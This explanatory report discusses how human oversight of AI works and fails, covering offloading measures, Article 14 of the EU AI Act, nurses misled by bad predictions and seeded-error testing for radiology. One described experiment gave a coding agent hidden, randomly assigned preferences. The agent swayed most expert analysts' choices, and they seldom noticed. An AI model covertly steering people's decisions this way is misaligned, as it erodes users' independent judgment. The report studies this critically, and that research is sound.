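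In the main validation, 40 experienced freelance developers built small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research had found that people rely more on tools under time pressure, so a valid measure should be higher in the one-hour group. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the time limit had no effect.

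| Measure | One-hour limit | Four-hour limit | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offloading score | 0.451 | 0.308 | 0.018 |
| Share of steps that involved AI | 16.4% | 9.7% | 0.03 |
| Share of the code that came from AI | 15.2% | 5.2% | 0.072 |
| Self-reported mental load | 3.63 | 3.56 | 0.881 |

(The paper's abstract gives the increase in the offloading score as 43%, but these averages imply 46%.)

Padmakumar and colleagues conclude that their score detects a difference that existing measures miss, but the share of steps that involved AI also separated the two groups. This share can be calculated without a hypothetical workflow, yet the paper uses it only to describe the data and does not treat it as an alternative to the score. The study therefore shows that the score responds to time pressure, but not that estimating m is worth the extra effort.

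In the recordings, the developers with one hour reused the AI's output directly in 25.6% of their interactions and rejected it in 15.6%. Those with four hours reused it directly in 11.9% and rejected it in 22.8%.

A high offloading score doesn't mean that someone relied on AI too much. After finishing, the developers answered ten questions about how their own code worked. Those with higher scores did slightly worse, but the correlation was only −0.145, which could easily be chance among 40 people. It strengthened to −0.440 when the researchers left out a cluster of 11 developers who had fairly high offloading scores and understood their code well. Leaving out the people who least fit a trend will make almost any trend look stronger, so the second figure is not good evidence of a general pattern. Five of the 11 said they had used AI for features they didn't know how to build, and they seem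 to have learned from it.

### A coin flip in place of a right answer

The offloading score measures how much work an agent took over, but not how much it influenced the person's judgment. Many choices in a long piece of work have no right answer, so researchers can't test for over-reliance by checking whether people followed wrong advice. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports an experiment that avoids this problem by randomising the agent's preferences.

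In one study, 50 analysts with experience in causal inference, the statistical methods for working out whether one thing causes another, spent about an hour working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Their task was to estimate how well an advisory programme for farmers in a fictional cooperative had worked, and to recommend whether to expand or end it.

The analysts faced four choices, each with two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) gives examples: whether to measure crops per hectare or per dollar spent, which of two statistical methods to use, and whether the estimate should cover every farm in the cooperative or only those that had joined the programme.

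A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each of the four choices and for the final recommendation. The agent had instructions to argue for that option honestly, without distorting the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted its position. The analysts didn't know about these instructions.

An analyst who ignored the agent would choose the option picked by the coin flip half the time, but these analysts chose it 86% of the time. They chose a given option in about 86% of cases when the agent argued for it and 14% when it argued for the alternative. The same difference of 72 percentage points would result if the coin flip had determined 72% of the choices and the analysts had made the rest independently.

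KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the paper, reports that in 77% of the decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and that in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

Analysts who had a view switched 60% of the time when the agent opposed it, compared with 6% when the agent agreed, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax. These percentages probably rest on few cases. If the agent spoke first in 77% of 200 decisions, the analysts could have stated a view beforehand in at most about 46, and the agent would have opposed roughly half of those.

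The agent had a smaller direct effect on the final recommendation, and the evidence for it is weak. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. The planned analysis estimated the effect at 17 percentage points (p = 0.069). TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that the p-value was 0.037 without adjusting for the analysts' characteristics, and that both p-values come from one-sided tests, which are easier to pass than two-sided ones.

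The analysts had a reason to resist the agent at this stage, because they could compare their new estimate with the level of effectiveness the programme had to reach. But that estimate depended on the four earlier choices. Herdağdelen and colleagues found that the agent's preferences on those choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The group was small and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs to be replicated. It does suggest that an evaluator who examined only the last decision would miss most of the agent's influence.

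### What the analysts said afterwards

When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. In a questionnaire, 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

KIberblick's title claims that experts follow the agent without noticing it, which is more than this evidence shows. People justifying a choice usually give their reasons without saying where they got them. An analyst who had heard a good argument from a colleague might not mention the colleague either. The paper leaves open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. But none of them guessed that someone had assigned the agent's preferences, and those who followed the agent every time were as confident as everyone else.

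*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) similarly found that when an agent adapted its arguments to a user's circumstances, without adding evidence, it influenced people's decisions more, but they did not rate it as more trustworthy or competent.

TecnoAndroid fairly objects that someone who follows a convincing and methodologically sound argument has not given up her independence. Both options were defensible, so nobody made a mistake by following the agent, and the experiment can't measure over-reliance. But if the coin had landed the other way, most of these analysts would have chosen the other option and probably defended it with the opposite arguments. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might disagree with it, and the analysts often didn't ask.

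An agent's default choices matter more when many people use the same agent. An agent with no assigned preferences chose the same five options in 91% of test runs. If two analysts each follow the same agent 86% of the time, they will agree on any one choice 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²) and on all four choices 33% of the time. If each had chosen at random, they would agree on all four 6% of the time. Anyone comparing their reports could mistake agreement caused by the agent for independent confirmation.

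That calculation may exaggerate the problem, because the researchers had told the agent to argue for a side, and an ordinary agent may argue less forcefully. Herdağdelen and colleagues also point out that they tested only one task, with artificial data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming, and nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. People who know a subject well might defend their own choices more often. The researchers registered their analysis plan publicly, but only after 17 participants had started, which weakens its protection against fitting the analysis to the results.

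The experiment can't show whether the analysts would have done better without the agent, because the coin flip only decided which option the agent favoured. Another 11 analysts chose to work without an agent. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the 50 who used one, and six of the 11 made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50. The agent may not explain these differences, because the 11 had less experience on average and weren't assigned to their group at random.

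### What a quick approval means

Companies that sell agents have records of millions of sessions, but these are harder to interpret without random assignment. Claude Code normally asks users to approve certain actions, but they can let it proceed without asking. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic analysis in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The share of work steps that users interrupted also rose with experience, from about 5% to 9%.

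Anthropic sees a change of strategy where the first trend alone might suggest complacency. The rise in interruptions fits this interpretation, in which experienced users stop checking every action and step in when something looks wrong. But interruptions could rise even if users objected no more often than before, because a user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, while one who lets it run has to interrupt. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start, while warier people stopped using it. Following the same users over time would help to separate these explanations.

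Approving every action by hand is tedious. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that a typical session has about four prompts, each of which sets off about ten actions. A programmer who had to approve them all would get about 40 requests per session, nearly all of them harmless. This is similar to the monitoring job that Bainbridge thought people could not do well.

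The time a person takes to approve an agent's request is also ambiguous. Someone who approves a 400-line change after 20 seconds can't have read it all in that time, but may have watched the agent write it, or know that a good set of tests will catch most mistakes. For a request to list the files in a folder, 20 seconds is more than enough. A slow approval is even harder to interpret, because the person may have been reading carefully or away from the desk. The time between the request and the approval is therefore only an upper limit on how long the person spent reviewing it at that point, and it is of little use unless the researcher also knows how long and how risky the change was.

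A firm can also look at what happens to the code afterwards. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues review before merging it into the shared code. If the change causes trouble, someone can revert it. Here are some invented figures from before and after a firm introduces an agent:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per week | 100 | 200 |
| Merged | 80 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
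| Merged, then reverted | 4 (5%) | 8 (5%) |

The stable percentages may mean that the firm now gets twice as much work of the same quality. But the number of faulty changes that people found in the shared code has also doubled. If the same reviewers work the same hours, each pull request gets half as much of their time, so they may be missing more faults. The revert rate leaves out those faults until someone finds them, which could take months. The firm could learn more by having someone carefully review a random sample of merged changes from both periods.

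### Who made the decision

Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. A language model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work.

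The analyst experiment gives a reason to doubt the 70%, because it is easier to tell from a transcript who announced a decision than who shaped it. If the agent argues for measuring crops per hectare and the analyst replies, "Fine, use yield per hectare," a model that reads the transcript might attribute the decision to her, although a coin flip largely determined it.

Users who delegate more may still supervise just as well. In sessions where Anthropic's classifier rated the user an expert in the task, the agent took about 12 actions per prompt, compared with five in novice sessions. An expert can give precise instructions that let an agent work usefully for longer. Sessions by users rated intermediate or higher also ended in verified success (with evidence such as passing tests) 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices.

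But Claude inferred expertise from the same transcripts, partly from whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user. A user may look more expert just because the session is going well, which would inflate the link between expertise and success. The analysis compared only similar tasks, which doesn't remove this problem, but a short test of users' knowledge before the session would.

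### Privacy and companies that study their own products

Recordings detailed enough to show how someone works also reveal personal information. Screenshots can capture passwords, customers' data and messages to a doctor. Even ordinary transcripts can reveal a user's occupation, which Anthropic's classifier could infer in about 70% of sessions from clues such as file names and vocabulary.

The 40 developers in the offloading study installed the recording software themselves and handed over the files. An employee whose manager asks for the same recordings is less free to refuse. If she thinks a high offloading score will count against her, she may also change how she works, for example by retyping the agent's code. A firm could reduce both problems by letting an outside researcher collect the recordings and report only group results.

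Anthropic has a model classify the transcripts so that researchers can work with totals instead of reading individual sessions. This protects users' privacy, but outsiders can't reread the sessions to check the classifications. Anthropic compared the classifications with automatic logs, and more than 90% of the sessions classified as writing or changing code showed code changes. This check is useful, but it covers an easy question and doesn't show that the classifier can accurately identify who made a decision.

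Anthropic also has an interest in the results when it studies its own product, because it benefits if customers believe that they stay in charge of its agent. It did publish an experiment in which its agent swayed most of the choices, which is some evidence that it doesn't suppress unwelcome findings, but readers can't know what else it measured and left unpublished. Its records cover only its own customers, mostly programmers, who may differ from radiologists or judges in how closely they watch an agent.

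Outsiders can do some of this work without a company's records. The offloading study recorded people's screens, so its participants could use whichever AI tools they liked. An independent group could repeat the coin-flip experiment with another company's agent and with people who know their subject well, because it requires only a task with several defensible choices and an agent that accepts hidden instructions.

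## Designing a safety evaluation of a joint decision

Records of people using an AI system exist only after it is installed. A hospital deciding whether to install one has to find out beforehand whether its staff will catch the system's dangerous errors. European law will soon make many organisations rely on staff to catch such errors.

### What the law assumes

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the current text (European Commission, *Article 14*), the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists CV-sorting software and some systems that control access to public services among the high-risk uses.

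These duties do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The EU postponed the dates because technical standards were late, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, though a separate rule covers public authorities. A private hospital that installs diagnostic software in 2027 could therefore use it for years without Article 14 applying.

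People can be aware of a bias and still fail to resist it. In Skitka's second experiment, students who learned about automation bias missed as many unannounced events as the others. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn that developers may treat the Act's awareness rule as a duty to print a notice. They argue that a notice would not be enough because Article 14 requires effective oversight, so somebody has to check that the measures work.

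Laux and Ruschemeier point out that, after an accident, a single decision is rarely enough to prove that automation bias was the cause, because the same person might have made the same mistake alone. They expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could look for signs of inattention in the time stamps of decisions. But a quick approval is ambiguous, as the records of coding agents showed. An experiment before deployment can supply the repeated decisions that a court case lacks.

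The experiment has to take place where people will use the system. A developer that tests its software on rested volunteers learns little about how a radiologist with 40 scans waiting would use it. The developer controls the screen and the instructions, while the hospital controls the workload and the training, and all of these affect automation bias. Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes the developer alone responsible for helping users stay aware of this bias.

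For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, Article 14 also usually requires two people to verify each match separately. If each person misses 60% of the system's false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss 36%. If the same resemblances mislead both people, that figure could stay close to 60%. The second check therefore helps less when their mistakes are more correlated, but nobody is required to measure that correlation.

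Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, objects more broadly that most of the evidence shows people failing to provide the protection these policies are meant to ensure. He argues that the policies also do harm, because they make it seem safe to adopt an algorithm and let vendors and policymakers escape responsibility when it fails. The Allegheny call screeners, who were less likely to follow scores that a fault had distorted, are a partial counterexample. But they had their own evidence about each family, and a rule that requires a human reviewer doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will have such evidence.

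### Nurses with good and bad predictions

Tests of the AI alone can't show whether a joint decision is safe. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, argue that benchmarks, which score an AI system on a fixed set of tasks, can't capture how people interpret its output and act on it.

Joint Activity Testing is a method for studying the person and the AI together, across cases where the AI does well, moderately or badly. Its developers published a study of nurses in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025 and described the study in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). In it, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with an AI estimate of the patient's percentage chance of needing emergency attention,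 with AI annotations highlighting relevant data, or with both.

The researchers measured how well people distinguished emergencies from other cases, and how this changed as the AI's predictions went from right to misleading. People did 53% to 67% better than they did without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

The score can fall by more than 100% because it depends on the gap between two average ratings, which can become negative. Suppose nurses without AI rate their worry at 7 on average for emergencies and 4 for patients who are fine, a gap of 3 points. A 60% improvement widens the gap to 4.8 points, and a 100% fall closes it. After a 120% fall, the nurses' average worry is 0.6 points higher for the patients who are fine than for the emergencies.

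An average would have hidden this. If the AI improved performance by 60% on nine cases in ten and worsened it by 108% on the tenth, the average would be a 43% improvement. The average would stay positive unless the AI was badly misleading in more than a third of cases. This calculation treats predictions as either good or terrible, but the real ones varied by degree. A hospital that saw only the average would probably buy the tool and learn about the harmful cases only afterward.

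Separate tests of the nurses and the AI would also have misled the hospital, because they would have suggested that the nurses could make up for the AI's weaknesses. Without AI, the nurses easily judged some cases that the algorithm handled poorly, but they misjudged those same cases when they saw its misleading predictions. Follow-up analyses suggested that the nurses couldn't reliably tell good predictions from bad ones, and the researchers don't think laziness explains the result.

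Annotations without a prediction had a similar but weaker effect, and adding annotations to a prediction made no significant difference. Showing people where to look may therefore be safer than giving them a prediction, which is consistent with Jain's fact-checking experiment, but it doesn't remove the danger.

The study used only ten cases, so its worst results probably depend on a few predictions, and other predictions might mislead people less. It also measured ratings of concern rather than treatment decisions, and it included only a dozen licensed nurses, too few to show whether experience protects people from being misled. The study is strong evidence that misleading predictions can cancel out what people know, but weaker evidence of how much harm a particular tool would do.

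### How many errors get past the reviewer

Suppose a hospital group scans 20,000 patients a year for clots in the lungs, and one in ten has a clot. It wants AI software to draft the reports and radiologists to check and sign them. The evaluation must test whether the radiologists will catch the software's dangerous errors, which are drafts that report no clot when there is one. The software makes such an error on 1 scan in 100.

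missed clots = rate of dangerous AI errors × share of those errors that the radiologist misses

The answer depends on where the hospital gets the second number.

| Test used to estimate the miss rate | Miss rate | Missed clots per 1,000 scans | Missed clots per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists read scans with all kinds of clot, without the software | 3% | 0.3 | 6 |
| Radiologists read only scans that the software gets wrong, without its drafts | 10% | 1 | 20 |
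| Radiologists read those same scans with the wrong draft on screen | 60% | 6 | 120 |

The miss rate rises from 3% to 10% because people and software tend to miss the same difficult clots, as the theory of correlated errors predicts. The further rise to 60% comes from the radiologist seeing an incorrect draft. Hiding the draft until she has recorded her own reading might reduce this second rise, but it can't reduce the first.

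Whether six missed clots per 1,000 scans is too many depends on how many radiologists miss without the software. They now miss three of the 100 clots in every 1,000 scans. If they accept all the software's correct findings, the pair will miss six, twice as many as now. The separate tests predicted one or fewer. The hospital is buying the software to save time, so it might reasonably demand that the pair miss no more than three. The software makes ten dangerous errors per 1,000 scans, so to meet that limit, radiologists can miss at most 30% of them.

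### What a perfect score proves

Suppose radiologists catch every seeded error in a test. The hospital still can't conclude that they never miss one. If their true miss rate is m, the chance that they catch n independent errors in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. The largest miss rate that remains plausible, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

For small values of m, the solution is close to m = 3/n. After 30 errors and no misses, the miss rate could still be about 10%. To show that it is below 1%, the hospital needs about 300 errors with no misses. One miss raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n, so the hospital would need about 475 errors.

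The hospital in the example needs much less evidence because its limit is 30%. Nine catches in a row would be enough. If a vendor claims that human reviewers make its product "safe" but doesn't give a maximum miss rate, no number of tests can confirm the claim.

The formula also assumes that the errors are independent. If ten radiologists each see the same 30 wrong drafts and catch them all, the hospital has 300 decisions but only 30 different errors. The upper limit on the miss rate for a new error is then nearer 10% than 1%. Three hundred catches by one careful radiologist would also show little about her colleagues.

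### Why planted errors are easier to catch

If 1 in 100 drafts contained an error, as in real use, a test with 300 errors would need 30,000 drafts. At two minutes each, radiologists would need 1,000 hours to review them. If one draft in five were wrong, the test would take only 50 hours, but it would be easier than the job because radiologists would come to expect errors.

Signal detection theory shows how much their expectations alone could matter. Suppose a radiologist's sensitivity (d′) to wrong drafts is 2, and she considers missing one 20 times as bad as challenging a correct draft. She should challenge a draft when the evidence against it exceeds this threshold:

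threshold = d′ ÷ 2 + ln(right drafts per wrong draft ÷ 20) ÷ d′

When one draft in five is wrong, the reviewer's threshold for flagging a draft is 0.2, and she misses about 4% of the errors. When one in 100 is wrong, the threshold rises to 1.8 and she misses about 42%. She can tell right drafts from wrong ones equally well in both cases, and she is doing her best in both. Fatigue and complacency could make her miss even more.

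A hospital can randomly assign radiologists to sets of drafts with different error rates to test whether they miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. If they do, the hospital should expect them to miss an even larger share at work, where errors are rarer still, and shouldn't use the result from the sets with many errors to predict how they will perform there.

### A staged test in one hospital group

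The hospital should write down its definition of a dangerous error, its limits and its analysis plan before it collects results. Otherwise it may decide afterwards that a missed clot was too small to count. Two reviewers can disagree about the definition even when the numbers look simple and neither has missed anything. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier borrow, a hiring system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's. The developer counts this as unfair because it is below its limit of 80%, but the employer may still judge the process fair.

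**Fieldwork.** Observers spend several weeks watching how radiologists read and sign reports, including at night. The National Academies report explains why this should come first. A system for detecting diabetic eye disease matched specialists in controlled tests but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand, because of conditions its developers discovered only in the field. The observers might find that a junior doctor reads the draft to the ward by telephone before a radiologist has signed it. Catching an error at signing would then be too late, so the experiment has to measure when radiologists catch errors as well as whether they do.

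**Seeded-error experiment.** The hospital runs the software on archived scans with known diagnoses and collects clots that the software missed, so the planted errors are realistic. The experiment uses the same screens and time limits that the observers saw. Ten radiologists read 100 drafts each and another ten read 500 each, with ten wrong drafts in each set. For comparison, each radiologist also reads, without drafts, some other scans that the software got wrong, chosen at random.

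Suppose the radiologists miss 10% of the errors without a draft, 12% when one draft in ten is wrong, and 18% when one in 50 is wrong. The last figure comes from 100 decisions, so its upper limit is about 26%, or somewhat higher because only ten radiologists made those decisions. This is below 30%, so the hospital can continue, but cautiously, because only one draft in 100 will be wrong at work and radiologists may miss more of the errors. If they had missed 60%, the hospital should stop.

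The experiment should also count how often radiologists reject correct drafts. Filling the screen with warnings can help radiologists catch more errors, but it may also lead them to dismiss real clots. Laux and Ruschemeier expect Article 14 to encourage developers to overcorrect in this way.

In a **silent run**, the software spends three months analysing all 5,000 new scans while the radiologists work without seeing its output. This shows how often the software errs on current patients. If it misses a clot on 1 scan in 50 instead of 1 in 100, radiologists who fail to catch 18% of those errors will let through 3.6 clots per 1,000 scans, and the hospital should not go ahead.

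Even in a silent run, a separate doctor should promptly check any scan on which the software flags a clot that the radiologist did not report, because the patient may be in danger. She should also recheck a random sample of the scans on which both the radiologist and the software found no clot. Otherwise the results will leave out the clots that both missed, which are the ones most likely to be missed later.

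**Limited trial.** The hospital now lets radiologists use drafts for a random half of the scans. The trial shows whether drafts save time and whether radiologists behave as they did in the experiment, but it is a poor way to find rare harm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from three missed clots per 1,000 scans to six, the hospital would need about 7,800 scans in each group, which would take more than nine months. With a shorter trial, the seeded errors remain the main evidence about missed clots.

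Evaluators should also decide before the trial how they will interpret its results. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports a study of CONCERN, an early-warning tool that draws on nurses' observations. Patients monitored with the tool were roughly 25% more likely to go to intensive care than those with usual care. More transfers could mean that staff recognised danger sooner or that they reacted to false alarms, and evaluators can tell which only from the patients' later health.

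**Monitoring.** After the trial, a second radiologist regularly rereads a random sample of signed reports without seeing the drafts. The hospital also occasionally adds an archived scan with a wrong draft to the queue, so that no real patient depends on the answer. It reconstructs any missed clot as an accident investigator would. The National Academies committee recommends keeping a repository where users can report unexpected behaviour, and tracking how each software update affects people's work. The hospital should run a new seeded-error experiment after a major update.

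The radiologists also need tests without the software, because they may lose skill while using it. Guidance from the University of York says clinicians need training and exposure to keep their skills. If the 20 radiologists each read 50 archived scans before the launch and another 50 every few months, the hospital would probably notice a fall in accuracy from 95% to 92%.

| Stage | What it can reveal | Result that should stop deployment |
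|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | Whether reviewers have the time, images and authority to check a draft | They don't, and the hospital won't change this |
| Seeded-error experiment | How often people miss the AI's errors when they see them on screen | The upper limit on the miss rate is above 30% |
| Silent run | How often the AI makes dangerous errors on current patients | The AI's error rate multiplied by the miss rate exceeds three per 1,000 scans, overall or for one group of patients |
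| Limited trial | Whether people behave at work as they did in the experiment | More missed clots than in the comparison group, or widespread signing of drafts without opening the scan |
| Monitoring | Whether the pair stays safe as people and software change | Unaided accuracy falls below a preset floor, or the miss rate rises above 30% |

When a test fails, the developer may fix that error and ask to continue. AI Frontiers argues against relying on such patches, because every test misses some weaknesses and a patch can create new ones. A radiologist who can recognise an unexpected failure and recover from it protects patients from errors that nobody has found yet. The hospital should therefore repeat the experiment with errors the developer has not seen.

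The whole process would take well over a year, and the software might change several times during that time. The developers of Joint Activity Testing admit that even their single stage is slower and more expensive than automated tests, and they are building software to speed it up. A small hospital could reuse another hospital's silent run if their scanners and patients are similar. The seeded-error results would be harder to reuse because they depend on each hospital's workload and staff.

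### When the person means harm

The same comparison can show how much an AI system helps someone do damage, which Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) call harmful capability uplift in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. They object that current safety tests mostly check whether a model will produce dangerous content, not whether that content lets a person do anything they couldn't already do with a search engine.

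They recommend at least three groups: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Dividing the third group's performance by the first group's gives the uplift:

U = people with AI ÷ people without AI

Suppose 2% of people complete a difficult task without AI and 10% complete it with AI, so U is 5. If the AI alone succeeds on 15% of attempts, the people are lowering its success rate, perhaps by ignoring good advice. This protects the public here, though in a hospital it would be a failure of the pair. The protection may not last, because users can learn to follow the AI more closely. An evaluation without an AI-only group would miss that risk.

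The ratio U can mislead when reported without the underlying rates. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% and a rise from 10% to 50% both give a U of 5, but among 1,000 people the first adds four successes and the second adds 400. If nobody succeeds without AI but someone does with it, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the AI has made a harmful task possible, but in a small study it could easily be chance. If none of 50 people succeeds without AI, the true success rate without AI could still be as high as 6% by the 3/n rule, so one success among 50 people with AI is almost no evidence that the AI made a difference.

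The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a study that is too small can make a harmful model look safe. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want studies to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, instead of the 80% that researchers often accept. Detecting the rise from 2% to 10% would then take about 225 people in each group rather than about 135. They also reject "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. Developers should have to show that the whole plausible range of uplift lies below a limit set in advance, much as the hospital has to show that the plausible range of its miss rate lies below 30%.

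Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so they use harmless tasks that need similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking whether performance on the harmless task predicts performance on other tasks like it, and give an R² above 0.25 as an example of a sufficient result. That threshold is low, since it leaves up to three-quarters of the variation unexplained. The volunteers may also be less determined than a real attacker, who could spend months learning to use the model. As with the nurses, an average over ordinary participants could hide the few cases that matter most.

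Large experiments also take months, and developers may release another model in that time. Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores and running new experiments when the prediction crosses a limit. But few uplift studies exist, and many of them are small, so a formula that uses many benchmarks could fit the old results closely and still predict the next one badly. It would also miss any uplift from a better interface or more practised users, because neither changes a benchmark score.
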